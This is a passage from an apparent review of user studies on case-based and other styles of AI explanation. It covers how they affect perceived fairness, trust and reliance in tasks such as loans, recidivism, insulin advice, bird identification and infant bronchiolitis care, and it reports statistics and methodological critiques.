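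Binns and colleagues compared case-based explanations with three other styles. An influence explanation shows how strongly each feature counted for or against the person. A sensitivity explanation shows how much a feature would have to change to alter the decision, much like Dodge's suggestion of telling Mark that he would have been under the limit with 6 units. A demographic explanation gives the outcomes for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

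In each of three studies, people rated their agreement with five statements, including "The decision-making process was fair", on a five-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Explanations that each person saw |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 19 | a mixture of styles, and some decisions without an explanation |
| Online, separate groups | 325 | one style throughout, or none |
| Online, side by side | 65 | all four styles, for the same person |

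In the second study, the style of explanation significantly affected only whether the process seemed fair in the loan decisions (p = 0.046) and whether the factors seemed appropriate (p = 0.001). In the third, four lenders or insurers turned the same person down, and each explained its decision in a different style. The style significantly affected ratings of fairness and appropriateness for both loans and insurance. Explanations based on past cases consistently scored lower than sensitivity explanations, and occasionally lower than the other styles.

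People did not find Claire's case especially unfair until they had seen the alternatives. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the details of each decision. In practice, a loan applicant may see one explanation from a single bank or several from different banks.

In interviews, one participant objected that Joel's poor performance after a promotion didn't mean that Jing would perform badly too, because other things might have influenced Joel. Another thought that a lender should look at an applicant's ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". Participants liked explanations they could act on, such as being told that an extra £2,000 of income would have secured the loan, whereas telling Sarah about Claire's accident gives her nothing to act on. People may have favoured the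 sensitivity explanations for their advice, even though advice for next time is no reason to think that this decision was correct.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used the same four styles to explain a real classifier's predictions of whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The classifier was right about 67% of the time. The researchers recruited 160 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw one style of explanation and judged six defendants. They read a defendant's details, made their own prediction and then saw the classifier's prediction and the explanation. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that "How the software made the prediction was fair".

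The case-based explanation in this study usually covered more than one case. It gave the number of past defendants whose recorded features were identical to the current defendant's, and the percentage of them who had the outcome the classifier predicted. It described a single nearest neighbour only if no past defendant matched exactly.

Dodge and colleagues found that past cases got the lowest ratings, by a narrow margin. After they adjusted for people's attitudes to machine learning and to the use of race in predictions, past cases scored lower than influence explanations (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08), but neither difference met the usual threshold of 0.05. Dodge later claimed that people dislike case-based explanations, based on these two fairness studies and the insulin-advice experiments of van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021), which also measured what people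 did with the advice. Neither fairness study strongly supports a general dislike, since one found it mostly when people compared styles side by side and the other found only a weak tendency.

The choice of defendants may also have lowered the ratings of case-based explanations. Dodge and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations would help people notice racial discrimination, so two of the six defendants each person saw were ones for whom changing the recorded race would have reversed the original classifier's prediction. These defendants were close to the decision boundary, and the classifier's average confidence in its predictions for them was barely above 50%. In such cases, an accurate report on identical past defendants will often show that only about half of them had the predicted outcome.

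One participant reasonably objected that a defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. The problem extended beyond the special group. For 24% of the test data, between 45% and 55% of the identical defendants had the predicted outcome. An influence explanation doesn't show this, because it describes the classifier in the same way for everybody.

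The ratings fit this interpretation. People rated predictions for the special group as less fair than other predictions, and the gap tended to be larger with past cases than with influence explanations, though this difference was also not significant (p = 0.07). The gap was significantly larger with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations (p = 0.02), probably because a sensitivity explanation could state outright that the prediction would have changed if the person's race were different. If past cases scored badly because they revealed how weak some predictions were, the low score counts in their favour.

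Some participants had a more basic objection and asked whether any two people are really identical once more factors are considered. Others thought it fair to compare people with similar histories. The two groups would still disagree whichever past case the explanation used.

### Is it about being judged?

The Dublin result may differ from the fairness studies partly because people welcome past cases when they are assessing a prediction but resent them when they are its subject, such as when they are refused a loan because of what another borrower did. This can't be the whole reason, because participants in the fairness studies were also rating decisions about other people (Sarah, Jing and a series of defendants).

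Participants may have put themselves in Sarah's place. In the second study by Binns and colleagues, 34% had looked for a car insurance deal and 25% had applied for a loan. It is harder to imagine most participants in the study by Dodge and colleagues identifying with the defendants. In any case, sympathising with someone who has been refused a loan isn't the same as being refused one. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had nothing at stake and no chance to appeal.

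The studies differed in several other ways.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Binns and colleagues | Dodge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is it convincing? | Is it just? | Is it fair? |
| Rivals to past cases | rules, no explanation | influence, sensitivity, demographic | influence, sensitivity, demographic |
| Subject | blood alcohol | loans, insurance and other services | reoffending |
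| Past cases shown | one drinker | one customer or employee | usually all identical defendants |

The studies compared past cases with different types of explanation, which could by itself explain much of their disagreement. Past cases did better than rules in the Dublin study and worse than sensitivity explanations in the study by Binns and colleagues. Silva and colleagues tested explanations similar to all three. The average explainability scores were 177 for counterfactuals, 172 for past cases and 164 for decision trees, the order we would expect from the other two studies. But the differences between these three weren't significant, and past cases scored higher than counterfactuals for trust.

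The subject of the prediction probably matters as well. Once Mark has drunk 10 units, his blood alcohol depends on how his body processes them, which he can't control. Whether he repays a loan or commits another crime depends partly on his choices. People may accept that alcohol affects Tom and Mark in much the same way, but still reject Tom's choices as a guide to Mark's. That would explain the remark about Joel and Jing, which would sound odd about breathalyser readings.

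Ratings also depend on what people are asked, since a prediction can be convincing without seeming fair. One person Binns and colleagues interviewed called a decision "not fair at all really" but understandable from the company's point of view.

One experiment could separate most of these possibilities by explaining the same drink-driving predictions with past cases, rules or sensitivity explanations. Half of the participants would say whether each prediction was convincing, and the other half whether it was fair. Within each half, some people would judge predictions about strangers, and others would enter the details of an evening of their own. If the effect comes from being judged, past cases should do worse relative to the other explanations only among people reading about themselves. If it comes more from the wording of the question, they should do worse among everyone asked about fairness.

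### How much one question can measure

Apart from the surveys that Silva and colleagues used, most of these ratings come from a single question about each quality. One answer is a noisy measurement, since people misread questions, get bored or can't decide between a 3 and a 4. Asking several questions about the same thing reduces the noise. If the reliability of one question is $r$, the standard formula for the reliability of $k$ equally good questions is

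$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

where a reliability of 1 means that the answers contain no noise. With $r=0.4$, ten questions have a reliability of 0.87. Noise makes a real difference between two explanations look smaller, in proportion to the square root of the reliability. A difference of half a standard deviation would look like 0.32 with one question and 0.47 with ten.

Such noise is therefore a better reason to doubt findings of no difference than to doubt the Dublin finding that past cases did better than rules. It also matters less when people answer the same question repeatedly. Participants did so for three trials with each presentation in the study by Gates and colleagues, and for six defendants in the study by Dodge and colleagues.

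Repetition doesn't help if people answer a different question from the one the researchers meant. When Binns and colleagues tested their statements about justice, they noticed that people tended to rate whether they agreed with the decision, so they put a separate statement about agreement first. Even so, ratings of whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome correlated at 0.69, compared with 0.48 in a review of research on decisions in organisations and institutions.

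The same could happen with ratings of convincingness. Someone who already believes that a man who has drunk 14 units must be over the limit may call any explanation of that prediction convincing. Gates and colleagues left people to interpret "convincing" and "trust" in their everyday senses. Comparing explanations of the same prediction partly solves the problem, because the prior belief should raise all the ratings. A group that sees only the prediction also shows how convincing it is without an explanation. Silva and colleagues also asked single questions about whether people understood and agreed with each suggestion, but were more cautious and left the answers out of their main results because they did not come from a full scale.

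Hoeken's experiment with the anecdote about Groningen showed that even a reliable rating of an explanation may not reflect its influence. Ratings also don't necessarily match what people do. Silva and colleagues found that people who rated the explanations highly also tended to trust the assistant (a correlation of 0.56), but neither those ratings nor the kind of explanation significantly affected how often people accepted the assistant's suggestions, right or wrong.

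## What people do: experiments on reliance and accuracy

People's opinions of an explanation may not match what they do. Mark could drive home even after calling Tom's case convincing, or leave the car despite calling it weak. To learn how an explanation affects decisions, experimenters have to let people make decisions with advice that is sometimes wrong. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct comparison of past cases with rules.

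### Advice on insulin

The researchers invented a system that tells people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Each situation listed three factors, such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep, and the advice depended on one of them. The participants were healthy people who imagined being patients, because real patients vary in what they know about diabetes and are sometimes mistaken about it.

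One group saw rules, one saw past cases and one saw the advice with no explanation. Both kinds of explanation compared the advice with the alternative. If the system advised a lower dose because it was cold, people shown rules might also read that it would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. People shown past cases would see a similar day, when a lower dose had proved correct, and a much warmer day, when a normal dose had proved correct. These were in effect the nearest neighbour and the nearest unlike neighbour. The researchers expected people to learn more about the system from rules and to find past cases more persuasive.

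The first experiment tested understanding. Forty-five people, in three groups of 15, saw the system's advice on 18 situations. One group also saw rules explaining the advice, one saw past cases, and one saw no explanation. They then had to predict the system's advice on 30 new situations without any explanation, and name the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules named the factor correctly more often than either of the other groups (p < 0.001). People who had seen past cases did no better at this than people who had seen no explanation (p = 0.80). Neither type of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the advice.

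This may be partly because the task was easy. Even participants who saw only the output named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Participants also said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that learning from cases takes time. The 18 situations may have been too few.

The second experiment, with 45 other people, tested persuasion. Some of the system's thresholds were now slightly wrong. For instance, it treated heat as a reason for a higher dose only above 31 degrees, instead of the correct 26. Its advice was right two thirds of the time. Participants made 18 decisions with feedback, so they could discover that the system made mistakes, and then 30 more that counted.

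People followed the advice more often when it came with past cases or rules than when they saw only the output. The effect was clear for past cases (p < 0.001) and borderline for rules (p = 0.049). How often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between past cases and rules (p = 0.068), and accuracy did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = 0.19).

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. They counted how often people followed the advice overall, but the conclusion can be checked. Suppose that people follow the advice more often by $\Delta F$ and their accuracy rises by $\Delta A$. If there are only two possible answers and a share $p$ of the advice is right, the rise $s$ in how often they follow wrong advice is

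$$s=\frac{\Delta F-\Delta A}{2(1-p)}$$

If people followed the insulin advice 12 percentage points more often and were no more accurate, they must have followed wrong advice 18 points more often and right advice only 9 points more often. If the explanation made them follow all advice 12 points more often without affecting their judgement, accuracy would have risen by 4 points. The experiment is too small to distinguish a 4-point rise from no rise. People followed wrong advice more often unless their accuracy also rose by 12 points.

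The study is also too small to settle whether cases persuade better than rules. With 15 people in each group, an experiment has about a 25% chance of detecting a real difference of half a standard deviation. It would need 64 in each group to have an 80% chance. The direct comparison between past cases and rules was inconclusive, even though the effect was clear for past cases and borderline for rules.

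The researchers excluded one participant in the rules group who had followed only a third of the advice, and they report that this affected the outcome. Keeping that person would have lowered the group's average, so the borderline result for rules is fragile.

The past cases in this experiment were also always ones in which the advice had been correct. Even participants who received wrong advice therefore saw only the system's past successes.

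### Feeling able to judge

Both experiments ended with eight questions about how well people thought they had done. In the first, the rules group rated their understanding of the system higher than the bare-output group did (p = 0.001), although they predicted its advice no better. Across all participants, how well people thought they understood the system was almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice (correlation −0.007). In the second experiment, people's confidence that they could tell good advice from bad had a correlation of 0.15 with their number of correct decisions.

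Noisy questionnaires are not to blame. The reliability of the two sets of questions was high, at 0.90 and 0.82. People answered consistently, but about something other than their performance. (With so few participants, a measured correlation of 0.15 could reflect a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a moderate link remains possible.)

A likely reason is that people got no feedback in the test, so they couldn't know how well they were doing, but they could judge whether the explanations had been clear. A rule about temperature is clear, and someone who understands it may feel that they understand the system, even if they can't predict what it will advise.

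People's estimates of the system's accuracy support the same conclusion. In the first experiment the system was always right, but people guessed on average that it was right 75% of the time. In the second it was right 67% of the time, and the average guess was again 75%, even though people had received feedback on 18 decisions. They seem to have expected this level of accuracy before they used the system.

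### Guessing the system's answer

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues suspected in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that the usual way of testing explanations was part of the problem. Researchers often ask people to predict a system's output, which forces them to study the explanation, whereas someone who only wants to make a good decision can ignore it.

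Buçinca and colleagues tested this with photographs of 24 meals. A simulated system judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients in each meal, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers in two ways: by showing four photographs of meals it treated as similar, which is a case-based explanation, or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, such as avocado and bacon. The researchers regard the list as reasoning from general rules, though it contains no if-then statement and people have to work out for themselves what bacon implies about the fat content.

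In one experiment, 183 people guessed the system's answers. In another, 102 people answered the question themselves, and 65 of them received the system's advice, first with one kind of explanation and then with the other.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the system's answer: trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Guessing the system's answer: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
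| Deciding: correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who were guessing trusted the system more when it showed similar meals, and people who were deciding trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Both differences were significant and appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiments. So a researcher who used the guessing task to choose an explanation would have chosen the one that people trusted less when making decisions.

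People trusted the explanation that showed similar meals less than the one that showed ingredients, but they did better with it. When the advice was wrong, people who saw similar meals followed it 37% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw ingredients (p = 0.01). Overall accuracy hardly differed, because three quarters of the advice was right and the two explanations worked about equally well for that advice.

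Buçinca and colleagues think people accepted the system's advice without checking the list of ingredients because checking it takes more effort than comparing photographs. Photographs also make some mistakes obvious. In one trial, anyone who compared them could see that the system had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

It is less certain whether showing similar meals is better than giving no explanation. People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the advice (p = 0.02). But Buçinca and colleagues split the results into right and wrong advice only for the two kinds of explanation, so people who saw explanations could have done better mainly by following right advice more often.

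### Cases that expose a mistake

A past case can also show that the system has been wrong before. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) used explanations designed to do this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Half of their 26 participants used nine details about a person to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Everyone judged 16 people without the system, and later judged the same 16 with its help while thinking aloud.

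Participants saw an influence explanation for eight of the 16 people. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, with each neighbour's true class and the class the system predicted. The system was right about 10 of the 16 people, or 62.5%.

When shown past cases, participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks, which was better than the system and the 60 to 61% they managed alone. Copying the nearest neighbours' true classes would have made them right only 60 to 63% of the time, so they must have made better use of the cases than that. With influence explanations, participants were right 61% of the time on incomes and 64% on professions.

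Chen and colleagues also counted how often the system had misclassified both neighbours. The totals across the two tasks show where the advantage came from.

| | Decisions | Right when alone | Right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right, influence explanation | 130 | 73% | 88% |
| System right, past cases | 130 | 68% | 88% |
| System wrong, influence explanation | 78 | 40% | 21% |
| System wrong, past cases, both neighbours misclassified | 23 | 65% | 87% |
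| System wrong, other past cases | 55 | 42% | 25% |

When the system was right, past cases and influence explanations worked equally well. When it was wrong and had also misclassified both neighbours, people shown past cases nearly always noticed the error, and nearly all the benefit of past cases came from 23 such decisions. When it was wrong but had classified at least one neighbour correctly, past cases misled people about as much as influence explanations did.

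These 23 were different because the examples themselves gave people a reason to doubt the prediction. Suppose a system says Mark is over the limit and shows him two similar men whom it also called over, although their readings were 31 and 34. Mark can doubt the prediction without knowing anything about alcohol. In this study, such a warning never appeared when the system was right, but it accompanied fewer than three in ten of the system's mistakes.

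These counts come from 26 people, most experienced with machine learning, who each made several decisions. Chen and colleagues ask readers to treat their statistics as exploratory. Thinking aloud also probably made participants more careful. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud about the meals, the participants' preferences resembled those of people guessing the system's answers, not those of people simply deciding.

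Participants' preferences were again a poor guide to which explanations helped them do better. Eleven preferred influence explanations, ten preferred past cases and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred influence explanations had done better with past cases.

Earlier experiments by Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, had the opposite result. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and what kind of forest covered a piece of land. Wang and Yin chose these tasks because people think they know more about one than the other. According to a later summary by Casolin and colleagues, influence explanations helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but showing them past cases did not.

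Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how Wang and Yin chose their cases. Wang and Yin showed one case from the predicted class and one from another class, and used only cases that the system had classified correctly. As with the insulin explanations, users could not learn from these cases that the system had made mistakes before. Because one case had to come from another class, it may also have been a poor match for the query.

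### Cases that make a mistake look reasonable

Past cases may even make a classifier's mistakes harder to notice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), 274 people tried to identify the species of 12 birds from photographs, using a reference picture of each species. Participants gave an answer, saw the system's suggestion and answered again. The system was right about seven of the 12 birds.

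One group saw only the system's suggestions, and a second saw the parts of the photograph that had influenced the system. A third saw the two training photographs that the system treated as most similar, without labels. A fourth saw those two photographs with the influential parts highlighted.

| | Final accuracy | Wrong at first, switched to right advice | Right at first, resisted wrong advice |
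|---|---|---|---|
| Bare output | 67% | 41% | 89% |
| Influence explanation | 66% | 33% | 84% |
| Past cases | 65% | 49% | 79% |
| Past cases with highlighting | 63% | 50% | 73% |

The two groups that saw past cases abandoned more of their correct answers than the bare-output group did. The difference was significant, though its plausible size ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points. The past-case groups also accepted correct advice more readily than the influence group. They followed more of the advice, both good and bad, and were no more accurate.

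Participants then saw four new birds and tried to guess the system's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong and the cases were good, people did 34 points better with past cases than with influence explanations. So the past cases helped people predict the system's suggestion, but did not help them see that it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues had warned that results on these two tasks can differ, as they did again here.

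The photographs are misleading because of how the system finds them. When it misidentifies a bird, the training photographs it treats as most similar usually show the species it wrongly chose, and often look like the bird in question. An amateur then sees three birds that look much the same. Casolin and colleagues describe another bird experiment, by Morrison and others, in which photographs that matched the system's wrong answer misled experts more easily than novices.

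Seeing past cases can make people judge a classifier's mistake less harshly, even when they know it is a mistake. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), an early paper on a twin system for handwritten digits, reports that in two experiments with 349 people, those who saw past cases judged the network's misclassifications to be more correct. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) asked people how correct and reasonable each answer was, how much they trusted the system as a whole, and how satisfied they were with it. The explanations affected only how people perceived errors.

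People can read a digit without a neural network's advice, so this isn't overreliance. They may reasonably find a misread 6 more forgivable after seeing zeros that resemble it, and that does no harm here. It would do much more harm if the cases made a mistake about Mark seem more forgivable, because he can't check the answer by looking.

In the same experiments, where people saw the network's mistakes for themselves, they trusted it less and thought it less reasonable once more than 4% of its answers were wrong. The insulin system was wrong eight times as often, but people still followed more of its advice when it came with an explanation.

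### Whether people look at all

All this depends on people reading the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had assumed that participants would, but many seem to have paid little attention. The study asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, and gave most of these participants influence explanations of a system's advice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, as a test of attention, and 87% of the people who received it did not follow it. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

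The participants were not careless in general. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, and those who answered quickly did no worse than those who took their time. People typically took about half as long to make their final decision when the system agreed with them. In the attention test, the system had agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read further.

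People would probably be just as inattentive to past cases, and this matters most when a person and the system make the same mistake. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the few people who corrected such a shared mistake usually did so because the neighbours' true classes contradicted both their answer and the system's. Someone who stops reading once they see that the system agrees with them would miss that contradiction.

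Casolin and colleagues describe a theory by Vasconcelos and others that people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against the better chance of being right. They therefore read more when an explanation is easy to check or a correct answer is worth more. Experiments often offer very small rewards. Casolin and colleagues paid their online participants a bonus of five cents for each correct final answer, and five of the 12 suggestions were wrong. If careful checking exposed half of the mistakes, it would have earned a participant about one extra cent per bird. Mark, deciding whether to drive, has much more to gain from checking, so laboratory results may exaggerate how often someone like him would accept a wrong prediction.

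### Points, ranges and rules

Most of the newest experiments provide only indirect evidence about the effect of showing people past cases. The experiment on comparables is an exception. In that experiment, step-by-step adjustments improved people's estimates, but there was no group without comparables.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested something close to a nearest unlike neighbour. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with a system's help. Some saw a counterfactual, an invented house similar to the real one but with a different prediction. Others saw a range of values for each feature that would have changed the prediction. The remaining groups saw influence explanations or no explanation.

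Later, participants chose between their own estimate and the system's. Those who had seen ranges chose the system's estimate significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, and they had also made smaller errors earlier in the experiment. Seeing a single invented house had no significant effect on participants' choices or errors. A range covers many houses, so it is closer to a rule than to a case. Perhaps people can't learn enough about where the boundary lies from one point on the far side of it. A real sale might have had more effect than an invented house.

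The advantage of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features of each house. People then relied on the system most of the time, whichever explanation they had seen. This is discouraging for explanations in general, because real records nearly always leave something out.

In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted how a model would classify wines or mushrooms. Feature weights helped more than rules with the wines, where each feature pushed the prediction steadily in one direction, but less with the mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. People could apply a rule while looking at it, but found rules harder to remember than weights. This may be why the people who had seen insulin rules could name the decisive factor but not predict the advice.

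In a drink-driving experiment, explanations had a small lasting effect on people's accuracy. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) cites work by Warren and others, who taught people about blood alcohol and then tested them on new drinkers. People who had learned from counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for no explanation. A gain of less than five points suggests that people learn rather little from explanations of individual predictions, even in a subject they know something about.

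How much an explanation can help also depends on how well people would do without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments, one on detecting deceptive writing and one on judging whether a text was positive or negative. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The two tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could add to what people could already do. By that reasoning, past cases could never have made people much better at reading digits, because people already read them well.

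### Why the results conflict

The five main experiments differ in what they compared past cases with, and in whether those cases could make a wrong prediction look doubtful.

| Experiment | Past cases compared with | Could the cases cast doubt on wrong advice? | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | bare output, rules | no, past advice was always right | probably followed more than with bare output |
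| Buçinca and colleagues | ingredients | yes, the meals could look different | followed less than with ingredients |
| Wang and Yin | influence explanations | hardly, the system was right about every case | no better than influence explanations |
| Chen and colleagues | influence explanations | yes, the system's past mistakes were visible | followed less than with influence explanations |
| Casolin and colleagues | bare output, influence explanations | seldom, the birds looked alike and had no labels | followed more than with bare output |

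The results may conflict partly because the experiments compared past cases with different things. The two experiments in which past cases reduced overreliance compared them with another explanation, while the two in which they increased it, or probably did, compared them with the bare output. Both results can be true if every explanation makes people more willing to follow advice, but good cases do so less than other explanations. Chen and colleagues had no bare-output group, so their results can't rule this out. But the difference in comparisons can't fully explain the conflict, because past cases did no better than influence explanations in the experiments by Wang and Yin or among the bird-watchers. Casolin and colleagues also mention an image experiment by Humer and others in which past cases helped people identify wrong advice.

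What the cases reveal probably matters more. In the two experiments where cases reduced overreliance, they could look wrong, either because they visibly differed from the query or because the system had misclassified them. In the other three, either the researchers or the system's own similarity measure had selected cases that supported the system. Repeating the income task with three groups could test this: one would see only the prediction, one would also see the neighbours' true classes, and the third would see all of this plus the system's predictions for the neighbours.

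A user's own knowledge helps with some of these signs but not others. Anyone can tell churros from sweet potato fries, but few people can tell two similar species of sparrow apart. Users don't need to know the subject to notice that the system misclassified both neighbours, which may be why the five weakest participants in the study by Chen and colleagues improved from 44% alone to 53% with past cases. People who know the subject also start with more correct answers that they could abandon. Among the bird-watchers, the explanations differed in their effect on reliance only for those already good at the task. Ford and Keane (2022) point out that very few experiments consider how much users know.

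How easily people can compare cases depends on the kind of data. They can compare two photographs at a glance, but a table with nine features takes work because they have to decide which differences matter. Text takes even longer, but reading it can teach people something new. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography, like those of two professors beside it, mentioned sophisticated art venues. The neighbours' true classes also suggested what the right answer might be. This helps when there are five professions to choose from, because rejecting a wrong one still leaves four.

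The drink-driving task has only two possible answers, so Mark would be right whenever he rejected a wrong prediction. But his data are in a table, and nothing in Tom's record will look odd to him unless he knows how much an extra hour matters. If the system also showed how it had classified Tom and Liam before it knew their readings, Mark could check those classifications without knowing the effect of an extra hour.

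## Studies with professionals and working systems

A doctor deciding whether to admit a sick baby is better able than Mark to judge a past case, because she has learned from experience which differences between patients matter. She also needs past cases less, since she can usually decide by herself. Results from volunteers judging birds or drinkers may therefore not apply to her.

### Advice on infants with bronchiolitis

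The Dublin researchers who studied drink-driving also worked on bronchiolitis, a childhood lung infection. Doyle's thesis describes a system that emergency doctors used at Kern Medical Center in Bakersfield, California, during a bronchiolitis season. It advises them whether to admit a child or send the child home. It compares the child with earlier patients on nine clinical features, including the response to treatment. With its prediction, the system shows the past case that best supports it, a short text comparing the two children, and a statement of confidence in the prediction.

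Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, reproduce a sample of the output. It included these features (retractions are the sinking of the skin around the ribs when a child struggles to breathe):

| | New patient | Past case |
|---|---|---|
| Age (no unit given) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Oxygen saturation before treatment | 99% | 98% |
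| Retractions before treatment | none | moderate |
| Heart rate after treatment | 129 | 129 |
| Temperature after treatment | 98.0 °F | 99.9 °F |
| Effort of breathing after treatment | same | improved |
| Decision | admit (suggested) | admitted |

The text below the table gives an a fortiori argument for the prediction: the past child was older and responded better to treatment, but still went into hospital. It then lists three points against this argument, all ways in which the new patient was less sick: a lower heart rate, milder retractions and more oxygen in the blood. The output ends with a statement of "reasonable confidence" in the prediction.

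A doctor can see from this where the argument is weak. She might also notice that the two heart rates in the table are identical, although the text describes one as lower. Rounding may have hidden a small difference. The text doesn't mention the higher temperature of the child in the past case, apparently because the system checks only whether a temperature is above 100.4 °F.

The earlier child's admission is weaker evidence than Tom's breathalyser reading because it records another doctor's decision, which may have been too cautious. A case base full of unnecessary admissions would contain a real precedent for each new unnecessary admission.

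Gates and Leake describe a formative evaluation (a trial intended to improve the system) followed by two studies. They report that 106 domain experts in the first study rated their confidence in the system and judged whether the past case given as an explanation was appropriate. In the second, 14 experts judged whether that case or the nearest neighbour explained the decision better. The 106 were probably patients rather than experts, because a single emergency department is unlikely to have had that many experts, and in a follow-up at the same hospital 12 clinicians rated the output for 109 patients. The 14 could be patients or experts.

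The difference matters because one doctor's ratings tend to resemble each other. If each doctor gives $m$ ratings, and two ratings by the same doctor have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ ratings are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 12 doctors giving about nine ratings each and a correlation of 0.3, 106 ratings are worth about 31.

*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Doyle and Cunningham, 2006) concludes that case-based explanations make the system more useful to practitioners. However, the judgements Gates and Leake describe are all opinions, so they don't show whether the doctors made better decisions.

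### When a marginal case is better than a close one

The doctors' preferences support the theory behind marginal cases. Aryal and Keane report that in the medical test, marginal cases explained the predictions better than the three nearest neighbours did. For a patient the system classifies as fit to go home, a marginal case might be someone who went home with a much higher temperature.

The drink-driving experiments don't show whether lay people share this preference, because the 30 people who compared cases for Cummins and Bridge never chose between a marginal case and one found by ordinary nearest-neighbour retrieval.

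There is still reason to expect marginal cases to be more useful for explaining predictions about sick infants than about drinkers. In the expert test of explanation-oriented retrieval, the expert preferred the nearest neighbour only when it was identical to the query. An identical case has no differences to dispute, but it is harder to find among infants, who are described by nine features, than among drinkers, who are described by five.

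To use marginal cases, people also need to know whether a higher value of each feature makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. A doctor knows that a higher temperature is more worrying. But someone who doesn't know whether an extra hour raises or lowers blood alcohol can't tell whether a man who drank for longer is a stronger or weaker precedent, and may prefer the case that looks most like Mark's.

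### Doctors disagree about which cases help

Walsh and colleagues tested whether it is enough to try out medical software on one or two interested specialists, as developers often do. Twelve clinicians rated the bronchiolitis system's output for children whom they or their colleagues had treated. Two paediatric emergency physicians who had published research on bronchiolitis rated the same output using the children's records. They all used a five-point scale, from "definitely not" to "absolutely", to rate whether they agreed with the suggested action and whether the past case and the text were each useful.

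The researchers measured agreement with the kappa statistic,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Their version gives partial credit for answers that nearly match. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians and the first specialist, for instance, had 93.5% agreement about the suggested action, but chance alone would have produced 87.2%, so kappa was only 0.49.

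| Raters compared | Suggested action | Past case | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and first specialist | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Clinicians and second specialist | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| The two specialists | 0.56 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The specialists agreed moderately about what to do with the children, but their opinions of the past cases were unrelated. When the researchers reduced the scale to three points, the clinicians and the second specialist had only 46% agreement about the past cases, against 43% expected by chance. The low kappa therefore can't be explained entirely by raters giving nearly every item the same score.

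This weakens any result that depends on one expert's taste, including the finding that an expert preferred the marginal case in eight of nine comparisons. It is also a problem for hand-coded utilities, because another expert might have written very different ones.

The clinicians consistently scored the system higher than the specialists did. Walsh and colleagues suggest that specialists may find any such tool less useful, which would make sense if they already remember many similar patients. But the specialists worked only from records, while the clinicians had experience of the actual cases. To see how much this mattered, one specialist read the records without the system's output and decided whether to admit each child, agreeing with the original decision for 93 of the 109 children.

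Doctors may also judge a prediction largely by whether it matches their own decision. Walsh, Thompson and Doyle (2008), in *Comparing the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, compared the clinicians' ratings with one specialist's. When a clinician and the specialist would have made the same decision about a child, they agreed about the system's prediction 88% of the time, compared with 71% expected by chance. When they would have decided differently, they agreed 62% of the time, about the level expected by chance. Doctors may therefore consider a past case right because it seems to confirm their decision, even when it has not changed what they would do.

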